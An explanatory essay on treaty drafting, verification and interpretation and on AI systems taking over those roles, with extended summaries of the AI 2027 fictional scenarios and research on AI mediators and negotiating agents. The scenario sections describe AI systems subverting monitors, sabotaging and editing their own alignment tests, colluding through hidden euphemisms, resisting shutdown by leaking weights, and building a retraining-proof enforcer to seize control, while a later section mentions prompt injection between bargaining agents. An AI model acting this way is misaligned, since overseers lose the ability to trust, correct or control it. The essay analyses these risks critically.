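# International Agreements Drafted by AI and Verified by AI

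## How states write, verify and interpret treaties

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Until now, people have written treaties and judged whether the parties keep them. States may come to hand some or all of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which would negotiate terms, draft the text, read the monitoring data and decide whether a party has cheated. The idea appears mostly in fictional scenarios and policy proposals, although software already does part of the work, such as sorting earthquake sensor signals to look for nuclear tests. Arms control is a good place to see what AI systems would take over, because rivals who distrust one another sign these treaties and have had to build elaborate ways of checking compliance.

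### From mandate to entry into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, shows the usual stages. States first agree on a mandate, which sets out what the negotiators may bargain about and in which forum. For the test ban, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva gave that mandate to one of its committees in January 1994. Delegations then make proposals, trade concessions and go back to their capitals for instructions. The strongest states do much of the trading among themselves. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history by a disarmament research group, recounts how the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with each other on scope and verification. The non-aligned states turned to the preamble, the opening passage on a treaty's reasons and aims, as one of the few places where they still hoped to influence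 the text. A preamble imposes no duties, but lawyers later use it to interpret the articles.

Delegations draft a treaty as they negotiate it. They put disputed wording in square brackets and remove the brackets as they agree, and choosing one verb over another can be a concession. Whoever writes the draft has some power even without a vote, since the others must argue against the existing wording. In the last months of the test-ban talks, the committee's chair, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, put forward a complete draft of his own. The parties also settle which language versions are authoritative. The test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO (2023), the body preparing for its entry into force, has equally authentic Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish versions, so no party can insist that the English prevails.

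States then sign the treaty, but signing a treaty of this kind does not yet bind them to its full terms. Ratification does, and each state ratifies by its own constitutional procedure, often a vote in parliament. The test-ban treaty also requires 44 named states to ratify before it takes effect. Several have not, and the collection *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

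Some of the rules that matter in practice are not in the text that states ratify. Amending the test-ban treaty requires a conference where a majority votes in favour and no party votes against. The operational manuals, which set out detailed procedures for handling data, are not part of the treaty. The technical staff may change them with the approval of the Executive Council, a committee of 51 member states. A person or program that drafted the manuals could shape how verification works without amending the treaty.

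### Findings and verdicts

Verification is how parties to an agreement gain confidence that the others are keeping it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verification mechanisms typically do this by detecting violations. The four steps are collecting data, analysing it, judging compliance and responding.

Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 500 deployed missiles each. To collect evidence, satellites photograph the bases and inspectors visit them. Analysts compare the pictures with the inspectors' notes and conclude that 512 missiles were at one state's bases on 1 March. This is a finding, a technical statement about what happened. However, twenty of those missiles were in a repair shop with their engines removed. The state is twelve over the cap if missiles under repair count as "deployed", and eight under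 it if they don't. Deciding whether they count leads to a verdict, the judgement that a party has or has not broken the treaty. If the verdict is that the state broke it, the other state may demand that the extra missiles be removed, suspend its own duties or leave the treaty.

A finding, such as a count of missiles in photographs, can be wrong because the images are poor, and better cameras can correct it. A verdict that a state has violated a treaty can also be wrong because it misinterprets a term such as "deployed", which better cameras won't fix. If a program that counts missiles also raises an alarm reading "treaty violated", someone has already built an answer to the legal question into it, perhaps without noticing.

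The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, explicitly separates factual findings from legal ones. In January 2026, its investigators reported on an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. After reviewing more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, which released chlorine and injured 35 people whom they could name. The report, OPCW (2026), nevertheless disclaims any authority to make final findings of non-compliance. It describes the team's factual findings as "intrinsically different from legal findings", which concern wrongfulness and its consequences.

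### Who gives the verdict

The test-ban treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements" on the nature of any event to the states parties. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations: 170 for seismic waves, 80 for radioactive particles and gases, 60 for very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 for sound in the oceans. An International Data Centre processes their recordings, partly by machine and partly through human analysts, and sends out lists of events. It also applies agreed criteria to screen out events that look non-nuclear, such as earthquakes. A state can have the centre apply that state's own screening criteria to the data, or install its own software there. But an event that the standard criteria have screened out will probably attract less attention, so the centre's analysis can influence a government's judgement.

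A state that suspects a test may request an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes in the Executive Council within 96 hours. The inspectors report facts and may attach any disagreements among themselves. The Council then considers whether any non-compliance has occurred, and the conference of all parties can suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures. States cannot use this inspection process until the treaty enters into force.

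Nuclear safeguards leave the judgement to a smaller body. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert civil nuclear material to bombs. The model for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), confines the technical conclusion to the amount of material unaccounted for in a given area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. Either a bookkeeping error or a weapons programme could produce such a figure. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state has complied. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the route from the inspectors to the Director General and on to the Board as automatic in theory, but warns of "treacherous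 political waters" along the way.

Under the model agreement, a state fails the Board's test if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that blocks inspectors can therefore fail without proof that it diverted anything. Arbitrators can issue binding rulings on most other disputes over a safeguards agreement, but the model agreement excludes this decision of the Board from arbitration.

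In June 2025 the Board used these powers against Iran. The Director General had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. He had also reported that, without credible answers, the Agency could not determine what had happened to the material. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It put off deciding when to send the required report to the UN Security Council. Such a finding does not by itself ensure that the Agency keeps receiving data. By the end of that month, after military attacks on Iran, the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026).

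In the chemical weapons regime, political bodies judge compliance in stages. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the part of the Convention on suspected breaches, inspectors deliver facts to an Executive Council of member states. The Council considers whether non-compliance has occurred and can recommend action to the conference of all parties. The Syrian case followed a similar path. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to resolve the gaps in its earlier declarations. In October, the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. The conference then suspended Syria's voting rights through the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession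 and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it.

Four years passed between the attacks and that vote, and a program could have matched the investigators' report to the treaty text in seconds, which is a real argument for automation. But the states were also deciding what to do about a government that denied everything and had a powerful ally, and later events suggest why they might want to keep that choice. The 2021 decision made the return of Syria's rights depend on a report that it had completed every measure. *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Meijer, 2026) reports that the member states restored those rights in July 2026, citing "a significant change in circumstances" since the fall of the Assad regime, although the old regime's remaining chemical weapons had not yet been eliminated.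 A program that applied the 2021 condition to the letter might not have taken the regime's fall into account, as the governments did when they voted.

### What the words mean

Every judgment about compliance depends on how the treaty's text is interpreted, and the text can often be read in more than one way. The test-ban treaty forbids "any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion, so it is arguable whether the smallest experiments are banned. The legal commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* starts from the premise that no legal text is ever free of doubt, so anyone who applies one must also interpret it.

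Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* set out the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Context includes the whole text, with its preamble and annexes, and any side agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties, any settled practice that shows a shared understanding, and other relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a term to have a special meaning, that meaning applies. Article 32 lets interpreters consult the negotiating record and the circumstances of the time, either to confirm a reading or to settle one where Article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or leads to an absurd result. Under Article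 33, a term is presumed to mean the same in every authentic language version. If a difference persists, interpreters adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose.

The ordinary meaning of "deployed" suggests leaving out the missiles in the repair shop, but the treaty's purpose may support counting them if mechanics can return them to service in a week. If both sides had counted such missiles for ten years without protest, that practice would weigh heavily, and so might a record of the delegations discussing the case during negotiations. Competent lawyers could still disagree, because the Convention does not rank these considerations in a way that always yields one answer.

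The Convention also does not assign interpretive authority, the power to settle for the parties what a treaty's words require in a given case. That authority seldom comes from a court. Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, observes that most cases before international courts and tribunals involve treaty interpretation, but this describes only the disputes that reach them. An international court can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented. The test-ban treaty sends disputes over meaning to consultation and negotiation, and to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent". Under the chemical weapons regime, governments likewise start by putting questions to each other. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a practice there of informal clarifications, technical assistance visits and Council decisions with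 specific targets. Usually the parties argue until they agree, or continue to read the treaty differently. Most disputes over meaning therefore never reach a judge, though this conclusion is based on treaty design and practice rather than a count of disputes.

### Language models and their reasons

The AI systems that might draft a treaty or judge compliance with it are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text one fragment at a time. Developers train a model on vast quantities of writing by having it predict the next fragment and adjusting billions of internal numbers when it predicts badly. Further training rewards answers that people or other programs rate as helpful and correct. The rules the model ends up following are spread across these numbers rather than written by a programmer, and researchers can only partly read them. If asked why it concluded that a state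 broke a treaty, a model will usually give a fluent explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that led to the conclusion. Human advisers can also misstate their reasons, but governments have long experience of judging them and know something of their interests.

The same opacity makes it hard to rule out misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to raters, and a system that has learned to look good may behave in tests exactly like one with the intended goals. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones.

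A government that receives a treaty draft or a verdict from such a system must therefore ask how it could come to trust terms and judgements it cannot check itself. If it does rely on them, it must also ask whether states still have the authority to interpret treaties or whether that authority has passed to the AI system.

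## Scenarios in which AI systems write the treaty

The most detailed accounts of AI systems writing a treaty are fiction. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, has published three: two alternative endings to an April 2025 scenario and a separate story from early 2026. In all three, rival AI systems far more capable than people design an agreement between the United States and China, and the agreement also serves a bargain that at least one of the governments doesn't know about. The stories are meant to explore a danger and cannot show how likely their events are. But they specify who talks to whom, who runs the tests and what the inspectors look at, and a reader can examine each of these choices.

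The problem these fictional treaties address was discussed before today's language models existed. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) considers the prediction that software at least as capable as skilled people would design its own successors, too quickly for anyone to deliberate or supervise. Some writers wanted regulation to slow this down. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, and some cited the failures of nuclear nonproliferation efforts. The paper examines how such software differs from nuclear weapons. In the AI Futures Project's stories, states escape the competition by having the software itself police the agreement.

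### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, which use each AI model to help build the next. The team wrote the scenario forwards from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in their notes that the dates roughly follow the most likely year in their forecasts, that their median forecast is somewhat later, and that they hope none of it happens.

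By October 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has signs that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the race ending, the company continues anyway. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is meant to serve Agent-4, and by the middle of 2028 it controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computers. Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but it has subverted the monitoring, and officials accept almost everything it recommends. DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and it recognises that Agent-5 is behaving as it would itself. The two agree to support each other's interests against those of humans. Each country's AI then persuades its own military that the other side is building terrifying new weapons, and both countries arm.

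The arms race gives the governments a reason to want a treaty, and in 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, they agree to stop. The AI systems propose the treaty's central term, that a new system called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Its official purpose is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two systems design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as each country swaps its old chips for new ones. The replacement goes ahead as promised, but the goals built into Consensus-1 are a compromise between those of its two misaligned designers. Neither government knows this, and no rival AI system remains that could expose it. Consensus-1 builds trust by curing most diseases and ending poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

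The governments in this story give up far more than the drafting. AI systems supply the threat assessments that make a treaty seem urgent, propose its main term, and build the machine that will enforce it. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many important people already believed a plausible story about why to trust it. That is easy to accept for everyday policy advice but harder to accept for an arms treaty, because both governments have intelligence services whose job is to doubt the other side's proposals.

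### The slowdown ending and its decoy treaty

In the other ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down. The company locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate. Researchers then ask isolated copies the same questions about Agent-4's earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries to make the next system serve it, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain then trains a new series of models, whose reasoning people can read at first. By April 2028 the series has reached Safer-4, a model far more capable than any person.

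In the story, Safer-4 is loyal to its American developers, but they cannot confirm this because AI systems wrote most of the tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. According to an appendix, the scenario makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and is not meant as a recommendation.

By then the two governments have already failed to agree on a more conventional treaty. In December 2027 their diplomats considered pausing AI development, merging research into one international project, or creating a regulator modelled on the IAEA. Both countries had been working on the technical means to enforce such options. But they did nothing, because neither government trusted those means to guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wanted to look as if it was giving in.

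At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates wear earpieces for advice from Safer-4, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. In practice, the AI systems steer both sides of the talks. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese this and offer to prove it if China gives them access to DeepCent-2's weights, the internal numbers adjusted in training. China suspects a ruse and declines. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 has designed and that China could run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, which indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security across those data centres, and the conversation stalls.

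In July, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without the Chinese knowing. It admits that it doesn't care about China, in deniable terms in case the message leaks. AI 2027 suggests that it might plant euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand and people would not. The two systems then divide the resources of space almost by calculation. Safer-4's side is more powerful, so it gets the rights to most of them and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will allow it in return for a few per cent more of the resources.

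Neither system trusts the other to keep this bargain, so they use a decoy treaty, a public peace agreement whose enforcement also enforces the hidden deal. The treaty appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. The two systems will jointly design Consensus-1, which is instructed above all to enforce the terms of their treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Chip factories convert to the new design, and the two sides upgrade their data centres in step so that neither gains by backing out. The story goes straight from the governments' agreement to the replacement of chips, without a ratification vote in which a legislature might have asked whether Consensus-1 had another purpose.

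DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leadership only about the peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, so American officials know that the treaty will betray China. "AI 2027" considers whether they could still warn Beijing by swearing to the facts under an AI lie detector, but concludes that China would not trust an American detector and that DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one. Around 2030, China's rulers fall in a coup that American and Chinese AI systems had planned for years, and a world government under obvious American control follows. The treaty in this ending therefore shifts power from states to AI systems, and also from China to the United States and to the small American committee that directs Safer-4.

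### The argument for a jointly designed enforcer

An appendix to *AI 2027* on coordination technology defends the idea behind Consensus-1 separately from the story. In the proposal, two rivals build a new AI system that either carries out a compromise between their interests or always obeys a treaty they have agreed on, and they replace both of their old systems with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that building such a system is impossible today but would be easy once developers can align systems much smarter than people. Companies already train models to follow a written specification of how they should behave, and a developer who could make a superintelligent system follow such a document could also make it follow a treaty.

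Cheating could occur during the second step, the replacement. Suppose one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. It then has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that runs treaty-compliant systems, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either country could keep a few hidden data centres, but once most of its chips run the new system, its own infrastructure is required to find and expose them. The paper concludes that neither side needs any goodwill from the other. The example depends on which chips the parties replace early, because a country that left its military systems until last would have little to fight. The paper notes that the parties can replace the most important chips first.

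This argument removes much of the need to trust the other government. But each government must still trust whoever designed the successor, and in the slowdown ending one of the two designers is lying to its owners. The comparison between a specification and a treaty also leaves out questions of interpretation. A system that always obeyed a cap on deployed missiles would still have to decide whether a missile in a repair shop counts as deployed, and solving alignment would not tell its builders which reading to choose. Negotiators often leave such questions open because they cannot agree on them, and an enforcer built to obey the text would settle them without consulting them.

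### A public treaty and a secret division of space

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from the same setting but assumes instead that three American companies are nearly level in the race and that Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. In comments published with the story, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's meek surrender was a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

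In the new story, Agent-4 weakens OpenBrain's security so that Chinese hackers can steal the model. It then forms a secret alliance with DeepCent's misaligned model, which becomes more capable with Agent-4's help and takes the name Deep-2. Meanwhile, a leaked memo reveals the evidence against Agent-4 to the American public. The White House orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the competing company Elaris Labs, to test each other's alignment. Over a week, the two models run hundreds of tests. Elara-3, which is aligned in the story, grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's record. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned.

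Agent-4 responds by releasing its weights publicly. More than a dozen governments adopt it, and it gains control over much of their military technology. In December 2027, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues its AI development. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a wider war, but the American response is restrained, so they contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for a share of everything else.

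The three systems settle on 50 per cent of space for Deep-2, 25 per cent for Agent-4, and 25 per cent for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 together get three quarters even though they would probably lose an open conflict. Elara-3 shares human values, which weakens its bargaining position in this story because it accepts a poor division to avoid the deaths that a war would cause.

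Consensus-1 will enforce both the secret division and a public arms control treaty on AI. Elara-3 reports the entire discussion to the White House, and only the most senior American officials know about the division. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that rely on them only about the public treaty. By the end of the year, the United States, China and the few other countries with enough computing power to disrupt a pause have signed it.

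Consensus-1 needs special chips, which will take nearly a year to make. In the meantime, the parties shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train new models on them. Foreign inspectors guard the data centres that stay open, while intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing below 5 per cent of the total. The economic damage is severe enough that some people talk about leaving the treaty, but the AI systems all advise their governments to stay in. The first new chips arrive in spring 2028, and by December Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

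During those first months, people can verify compliance with the treaty by walking through buildings and seeing that the machines are off. This method does not depend on any AI system's honesty. The states in the story abandon it because it costs too much, and the deception becomes permanent only after they do.

Alignment is difficult even for the designers of Consensus-1, so by the end of 2028 they are only fairly certain that it will honour their secret division. In the story it does, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space.

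In the same comments, Kokotajlo calls the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He takes it seriously because similar events happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies. These exercises are weak support, since the group that designs them also wrote the scenarios. The reappearance of Consensus-1 also adds little support, because the story's author borrowed it from *AI 2027* after trying one ending without it and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations.

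### What the deception depends on

A treaty could deceive its signatories in this way only if several conditions held at once. One is that people cannot tell what goals the successor has. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue for this by pointing out that a company today can write down the goals it wants and train a model on them, but cannot check whether the training worked.

Besides opacity, the plot requires that the AI systems, but not people, can put chosen goals into Consensus-1 and have good reason to think the goals took hold. Without this ability, the systems would have no reason to accept Consensus-1 as a guarantor, and if people had it too, they would find the hidden clause. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret a model's internal workings and keeps the discovery to itself. It is an assumption that a real system would make this discovery before human researchers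 and conceal it.

Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* challenges the same assumption by considering the AI systems' own interests. An advanced system may fear that its direct successor will be misaligned with it, and may deliberately underperform instead of helping to build its replacement. Gatlen also considers cooperation between AI systems infeasible. The 2026 story partly answers this objection. Its systems are unsure of Consensus-1, but they go ahead because waiting would be worse for them, since Elara-3 would soon outgrow them.

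The scenarios may also give people too few tools. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI system's powers grow enormously while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same. He adds that his arguments become stronger if AI takes longer to develop. In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a commenter challenges him to write his own version and predicts that he will struggle to explain how anyone builds analysis tools that resist Consensus-1's persuasion. Both points have merit. A government would need such tools before the negotiation began, built by someone other than the AI systems proposing the treaty, and it would have a better chance of getting them in ten years than in two.

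The AI systems must also be able to bargain in secret. Only the slowdown ending suggests a method, which is to use euphemisms in public writing. The race ending does not explain how the systems reach an understanding, and the 2026 story does not describe the channel they use for unmonitored contact. Coded phrases might carry an opening offer, but they seem a poor way to agree on a hidden instruction for a new AI system. Two systems ordered to design Consensus-1 together would, however, have an official reason to exchange technical material. People can also obstruct this kind of communication. In *AI 2027*, the researchers catch Agent-4 lying only after the company stops its copies from sharing memories.

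A reader commenting on the 2026 story on the AI Futures Project site raises another difficulty. Agent-4 and Deep-2 must show Elara-3 that they have the power they claim, yet they also want to hide the weapons they have been producing. In the story, their message confirms what Elara-3 already suspected, but a suspicion is a weak reason to give up three quarters of space.

The scenarios give the strongest support for the condition that the suspect influences its own test. Agent-5 subverts its monitors, DeepCent-2 runs security in the data centres where the older models test it, and Agent-4 edits the logs that its examiner will read. China's choices at the summit show how a careful government could end up with a bad test. Giving up the weights would have handed a rival China's best software, and the rival's AI had designed the alternative. So China built and ran the tests itself, on machines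 that DeepCent-2 controlled. An independent check would have required machines that DeepCent-2 had never managed. The scenarios do not address whether China might have kept some in reserve, a precaution that would cost a real government little.

The mutual test in the 2026 story was also compromised but still useful. Elara-3 came from a competing company and had no stake in protecting Agent-4. The President acted on a probability without waiting for proof. Chinese experts studied the published results with help from DeepCent's model and leaned towards the opposite conclusion.

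The remaining technical condition is that monitors can verify hardware but not goals. Another appendix to *AI 2027* lists four ways to check an agreement on AI. Intelligence agencies can look for large training runs, and inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off. Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips can report what the chips are computing, and advanced lie detectors might show whether officials are telling the truth. None of these would reveal the purpose of Consensus-1. The first three show only where computing happens and what kind it is, and officials who passed the lie detector might honestly believe that the treaty was what it appeared to be.

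Real proposals also concentrate on computing. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. He acknowledges that benign AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity, but under a ban inspectors only have to establish that certain computing is not taking place. Under the decoy treaty, inspectors confirm that both countries are moving to chips that run only Consensus-1. The hidden bargain is secure once a large majority of the chips on both sides have been replaced, so accurate monitoring helps bring it into force. The inspectors correctly find that both sides have complied, but monitoring compliance cannot reveal that the parties were mistaken to accept the terms.

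Governments must also be willing to sign, and the scenarios largely assume that they would be. In the slowdown ending, neither state trusts the available verification methods enough to sign anything in December 2027, yet both accept a far more drastic arrangement seven months later. Fear of war and public pressure help explain the change, as does the AI systems' own compelling case that the treaty is verifiable. Readers on the AI Futures Project site doubt that governments would hand over so much of the negotiating, and one asks why other countries would not grow suspicious when the United States offers to give up its lead. According to its author, leaders in the 2026 story accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AI systems can easily trick them, and because they see few options besides war. Only the last reason would still apply to a government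 that had seen through the deception.

Finally, the arrangement must resist later change. In the scenarios, the AI systems have good reason to want this, since neither trusts the other to keep a promise it could later revoke. Honest governments would want the same protection against cheating, so a clause that locks the system in place would not look suspicious in a draft. The scenarios assume that engineers could make chips that run only one AI system, and that its instructions would survive every attempt at retraining. In the 2026 story, the treaty could break down at any time while factories are still making the chips, and a government that discovered the secret in those months could withdraw and switch its old data centres back on. After Consensus-1 had spread to most of the world's AI chips, the same government would have to fight the AI system running its own infrastructure.

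## What AI already does in negotiation and drafting

The AI systems in those scenarios design a whole settlement between states. Real systems have done smaller jobs, and parties hand over more control in some of these than in others.

| Role | What the system does | What the party gives up | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds precedents, summarises records, translates | Some control over what its diplomats see | Daily use in foreign ministries |
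| Drafting | Writes text to the party's instructions | The first choice of words | Ministry use for routine papers |
| Mediation | Proposes compromises to all the parties | Control over which options reach the table | Experiments, mostly with the public |
| Bargaining | Makes and accepts offers for one party | The decision on what to concede | Experiments and some commerce |
| Design | Chooses the terms and the means of enforcing them | The decision on what the agreement is for | Fiction |

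Diplomats who use AI for research or drafting can check the output against the source or their own instructions, but they won't notice if the system missed a precedent. Using AI as a mediator gives up more control than it seems to. Each party can still refuse a proposal, but the AI gains the advantage of writing the text, as the chair did in the test-ban talks. When AI bargains for a party, the control that party gives up depends largely on whether it must approve a deal before the deal becomes binding.

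### Mediators that write the compromise

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes a set of candidate statements, for instance 32, meant to express common ground. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates. The machine then combines the predicted rankings under a ranked-choice voting rule and shows the group the leading candidates. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the machine repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

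*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at just over 56 per cent, a modest margin. The discussions also left groups less divided.

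Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the machine, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more to its success than any other part. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones leaned towards the minority. Designers can change this balance by changing the voting rule. An earlier version of the machine offered several rules, from one that weighed everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissenting member. Treaty negotiators can walk out, so they would probably want a rule that protects the least satisfied party, and they would have to agree on it before the machine wrote anything.

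Some critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason through a question for themselves. For states, the text with the widest support may also be one that commits nobody to much. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), experimenters placed language-model agents in human groups as ordinary members with no mediating role. At some ratios of agents to people, the groups converged strongly, but on more abstract, less informative expressions, and people resisted the agents' expressions least. The groups were forming shared conventions rather than writing law, but the same shift toward abstraction in a treaty would produce articles that are hard to apply, even if they are easy to accept.

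Weaker parties may also dislike having an AI relay their views. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 24 groups of Korean participants, each with three seniors and one junior, who worked through corporate decisions. In one version, an AI paraphrased the junior's private objections and mixed them with its own. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages they took to be machine-written. The group's mood improved when the AI posted only its own counterarguments. Larger states could likewise discount views that a small state relays through an AI, though an office exercise with 96 people is weak evidence for that.

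Models also do badly at cross-cultural mediation. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested whether they could tell when a mediator should step in. They chose the right turn less than a third of the time, and relied on superficial patterns in where messages fell in the conversation.

Researchers are nevertheless extending the role. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) works with the parties before talks begin to uncover the interests behind their stated positions. Its developers want to shift responsibility from the human mediator to the software but keep the results open to human oversight. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time but not the participants', so its own system gives each person an AI representative that deliberates in their place.

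The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has built a program called Strategic Headwinds to look for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire in Ukraine. According to KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), a public radio report, the center's researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position. News articles show the positions that governments have chosen to reveal, which may be far from what they would accept. The lab that built the program also has Pentagon funding, which alone would give Moscow a reason to distrust its suggestions.

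### Agents that bargain

Some companies already let software bargain for them. In 2022 Walmart used a platform from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one, as Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues note in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). For that study, they recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had every agent negotiate with every other. The agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often, and they earned more overall when the parties could trade one issue against another. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less and dominant ones claimed more.

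Some effective tactics had no counterpart in human bargaining. One was prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text that the other side's model treats as an instruction. A state would be exposed to this in every exchange if its agent read the other side's proposals directly.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed human approval. The company, which develops the Claude models, had Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. It then gave each employee a $100 budget and let Claude agents make deals for them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

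In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. The participants did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. The participants were volunteers from the company, which makes the models, and they were trading household goods. But a delegation trading inspection rights for missile limits may also fail to notice a bad deal, because it has no market price for comparison.

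The size of the disadvantage varies. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2 per cent more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 1,440 supply-chain negotiations. Every negotiation ended in agreement, but the models divided the gains very unevenly. A model's advantage depended on its opponent, so a government could not learn how its agent would perform by testing it against a copy of itself, and a rival would have little reason to share its own agent for testing.

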